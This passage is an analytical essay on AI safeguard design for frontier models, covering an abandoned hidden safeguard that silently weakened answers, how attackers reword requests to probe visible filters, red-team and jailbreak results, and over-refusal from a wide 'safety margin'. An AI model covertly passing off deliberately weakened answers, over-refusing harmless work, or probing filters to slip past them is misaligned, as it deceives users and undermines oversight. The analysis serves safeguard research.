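of information about which it is. A visible notice supplies the full bit at once. By the usual statistical standards, the developer would need about 80 answers with the safeguard and 80 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the success rate fell only to 75%, the developer would need about 1,100 of each.

Answers without the safeguard are also hard to get. Mythos 5 could supply them, but Anthropic controls access to it. However, anyone can compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, which limits what hiding the safeguard can achieve. If Fable 5's weakened answers were worse than Opus 4.8's, a developer who tried both would notice and switch. If they were better, the developer would get more help than a visible fallback gives.

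The intervention may also leave traces in the text. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. It tracked the apparent distress out of concern for the model's welfare, and the version it launched caused no increase. That doesn't show whether an attentive user could have told a weakened answer from a normal one.

### Why a visible safeguard blocks more

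*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement in which Anthropic reversed its decision to use invisible safeguards for requests about building frontier AI. Anthropic would now visibly send flagged requests of this kind to Opus 4.8, as it already did with requests about cybersecurity. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company wrote, and it said making them robust takes time. It explained that it could aim invisible safeguards more narrowly, which let it launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

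The reasoning holds up in a simple model where a filter blocks any request scoring above 0.8. An attacker who sees each verdict can keep rewording a request until it passes. If rewording can lower a score by up to 0.2 before the request becomes useless, the company has to block everything above 0.6 to stop this attacker. If one harmless request in 1,000 scores above 0.8 and one in 100 scores above 0.6, false alarms rise tenfold. An attacker who never sees a verdict doesn't know which rewordings helped, so the company can leave the threshold closer to 0.8.

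A quietly weakened answer also avoids the hint that, as Gaikwad showed, an openly withheld verdict gives to someone looking for the boundary.

Experiments offer only indirect evidence of how much visibility helps an attacker. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a study from the research organization FAR.AI, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report a success rate of 71% when testers could see which layer had blocked them and 33% when they developed the attack on another system. In the second condition, the testers also couldn't practise on their target, so the 38-point gap probably overstates the effect of visibility. The researchers recommend that companies give every refusal the same format and response time, which would hide which layer had acted but still let users know that they had been refused.

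Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much less precise the filters became after the reversal. The revised description in the system card no longer gives a share of traffic. It says that the filters shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research, and that Anthropic put robustness and coverage first and would improve precision later. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay about the episode, described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader wrote that the work was good and that only the notice revealed the switch. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it shows the kind of harmless request that a broader filter catches. It also shows that the user couldn't have reported the mistake if the safeguard had stayed hidden.

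A company can also reduce the need for a broad filter by making probing riskier. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that work across many requests. If Anthropic can use batch-level monitoring to catch people soon after they start rewording blocked requests, they get fewer tries, so the filter can have a higher threshold for blocking.

### What secrecy did to trust

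*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the loss of feedback as a main objection. Complaints about blocked requests have helped Anthropic make its filters more precise, but people can't complain about a weakening they don't notice. Anthropic would have had less reason to reduce false positives, and it could have extended the safeguard to new subjects without outsiders being sure it had. For the same reason, nobody could check Anthropic's statement that the hidden version had very few false positives.

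Much AI safety research resembles the development of frontier models. According to the essay, hardly any of the safety researchers its author asked could tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, and they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI", and asks why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for the other subjects. Its author builds models and so had a professional interest in the answer. The author later praised Anthropic's quick reversal but said it didn't fully repair the broken trust. Willison also welcomed the change, but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development altogether.

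The safeguard affected only 0.03% of traffic, but distrust could still be reasonable for users whose requests were flagged more often. Suppose normal answers are wrong 20% of the time and weakened ones 40%. For a user with 0.03% of requests flagged, the chance that a wrong answer was deliberately weakened is about 0.06%, which is negligible. For a researcher with 10% of requests flagged, it is about 18%, enough to make every failed experiment suspect. Most people were in the first position, but those who worked anywhere near the forbidden subject could not tell which position they were in.

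The hidden safeguard was also in tension with the constitution Anthropic had published five months earlier, under which Claude shouldn't pass off a deliberately weak answer as its best. Arguably, the constitution covers Claude's own choices, not changes Anthropic makes to the model as it runs, but a user who receives the weak answer can't tell which of the two caused it.

### The argument for hiding

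The same essay also gives the best argument for secrecy. Many automated attacks, including the UK AI Security Institute's on Constitutional Classifiers, use the result of each request to improve the next. An attacker who receives a slightly worse answer, or code with a subtle bug, has no clear result to work from and must judge the quality of every reply.

The essay asks why, if hiding safeguards works so well, Anthropic didn't hide them for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous. Anthropic's statement doesn't answer this. One good reason would be the harm to honest users. An engineer who asks Fable 5 to look for flaws in a hospital's software and gets a deliberately incomplete list may conclude that the software is safe. With a visible fallback, the engineer at least knows to look elsewhere.

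Readers of the essay disagreed about whether hiding the safeguards would work even against the intended targets. One argued that a well-funded adversary would learn to recognize the weakened answers after a few hours of study and then treat them as refusals, so only ordinary users would be fooled. Another doubted that anyone who had never seen the model's best work in this field could easily spot the difference.

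The first reader probably underestimates the effort of detecting a small drop in quality, which takes a thousand or more graded answers. But the safeguard was aimed at AI developers, who are unusually well equipped to do this because they routinely run thousands of tests on models, and much of the work they would ask for, such as speeding up a training system, has measurable results. Hiding the safeguard would therefore have worked better against a lone attacker than against a rival laboratory.

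### A bypass and an export ban

Before launch, testers had found the visible cybersecurity filters hard to get past. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its default filters. In a public reward programme, participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar filters. They made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of work and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal one. However, they couldn't run heavily automated attacks or go back a step after a block. The UK AI Security Institute took only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack, but it hadn't reliably obtained a complete one by launch.

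On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

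Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. The 99% figure covers only the one technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop, so it is a poor guide to how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic made the repair in under three weeks by training a new filter, which fits the general advantage of separate filters over trained-in refusals.

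Sources still disagree about whether the Amazon report showed a jailbreak. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, calls what Fable 5 did a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and says she is the only outside expert to have read the report, disagrees. According to Techzine, she regards it as standard defensive work and says no jailbreak occurred. She and more than a hundred other security specialists asked the government to lift the ban, which she warned hurt defenders more than attackers.

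Anthropic accepts that the researchers got past a safeguard but considers the result minor. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Much of the disagreement is about what the policy was. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests it believed to be harmless, an area it calls the "safety margin". The researchers found a jailbreak if the term covers anything that gets past the filter, but they may not have if a jailbreak must produce something the policy exists to prevent. The two definitions lead to different conclusions more often when the margin is wider.

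A wide margin also hides part of the policy from outsiders. Someone who carefully maps which requests Fable 5 blocks will find the edge of the margin, but not the point beyond it where Anthropic thinks real danger begins. This is a side effect of over-refusal, which also blocks users' harmless requests. Anthropic revealed some of the policy when it published a diagram of the margin, but the diagram shows only the order of the zones, not which requests belong in each.

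Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks to make such arguments easier to settle. The scale would rate each jailbreak on how much capability it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on added capability. It might score higher on ease of use, so knowing only whether it was a jailbreak would be of little help to a government deciding whether to act.

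### Waiting for better filters

By November 2026, Anthropic was holding models back because its filters were not yet good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presented several such steps as examples of what future laws might require. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

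This pause is separate from the better-known delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, so better filters alone wouldn't end the delay.

The release pause follows fairly directly from the trade-off Anthropic described in June, when it said that hidden safeguards let it launch quickly and that robust visible ones take time. After giving up hidden safeguards, it could still launch quickly by making its visible filters broad enough, as it did with Fable 5, and leaving users to put up with the false alarms. That option gets worse as models improve, because users lose more by falling back to an older model when the new one is further ahead. Amodei's statement doesn't make clear whether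 the classifiers were missing too many attacks or blocking too many harmless requests. Anthropic can quickly fix either problem in a visible filter by moving the threshold, but doing so makes the other problem worse.
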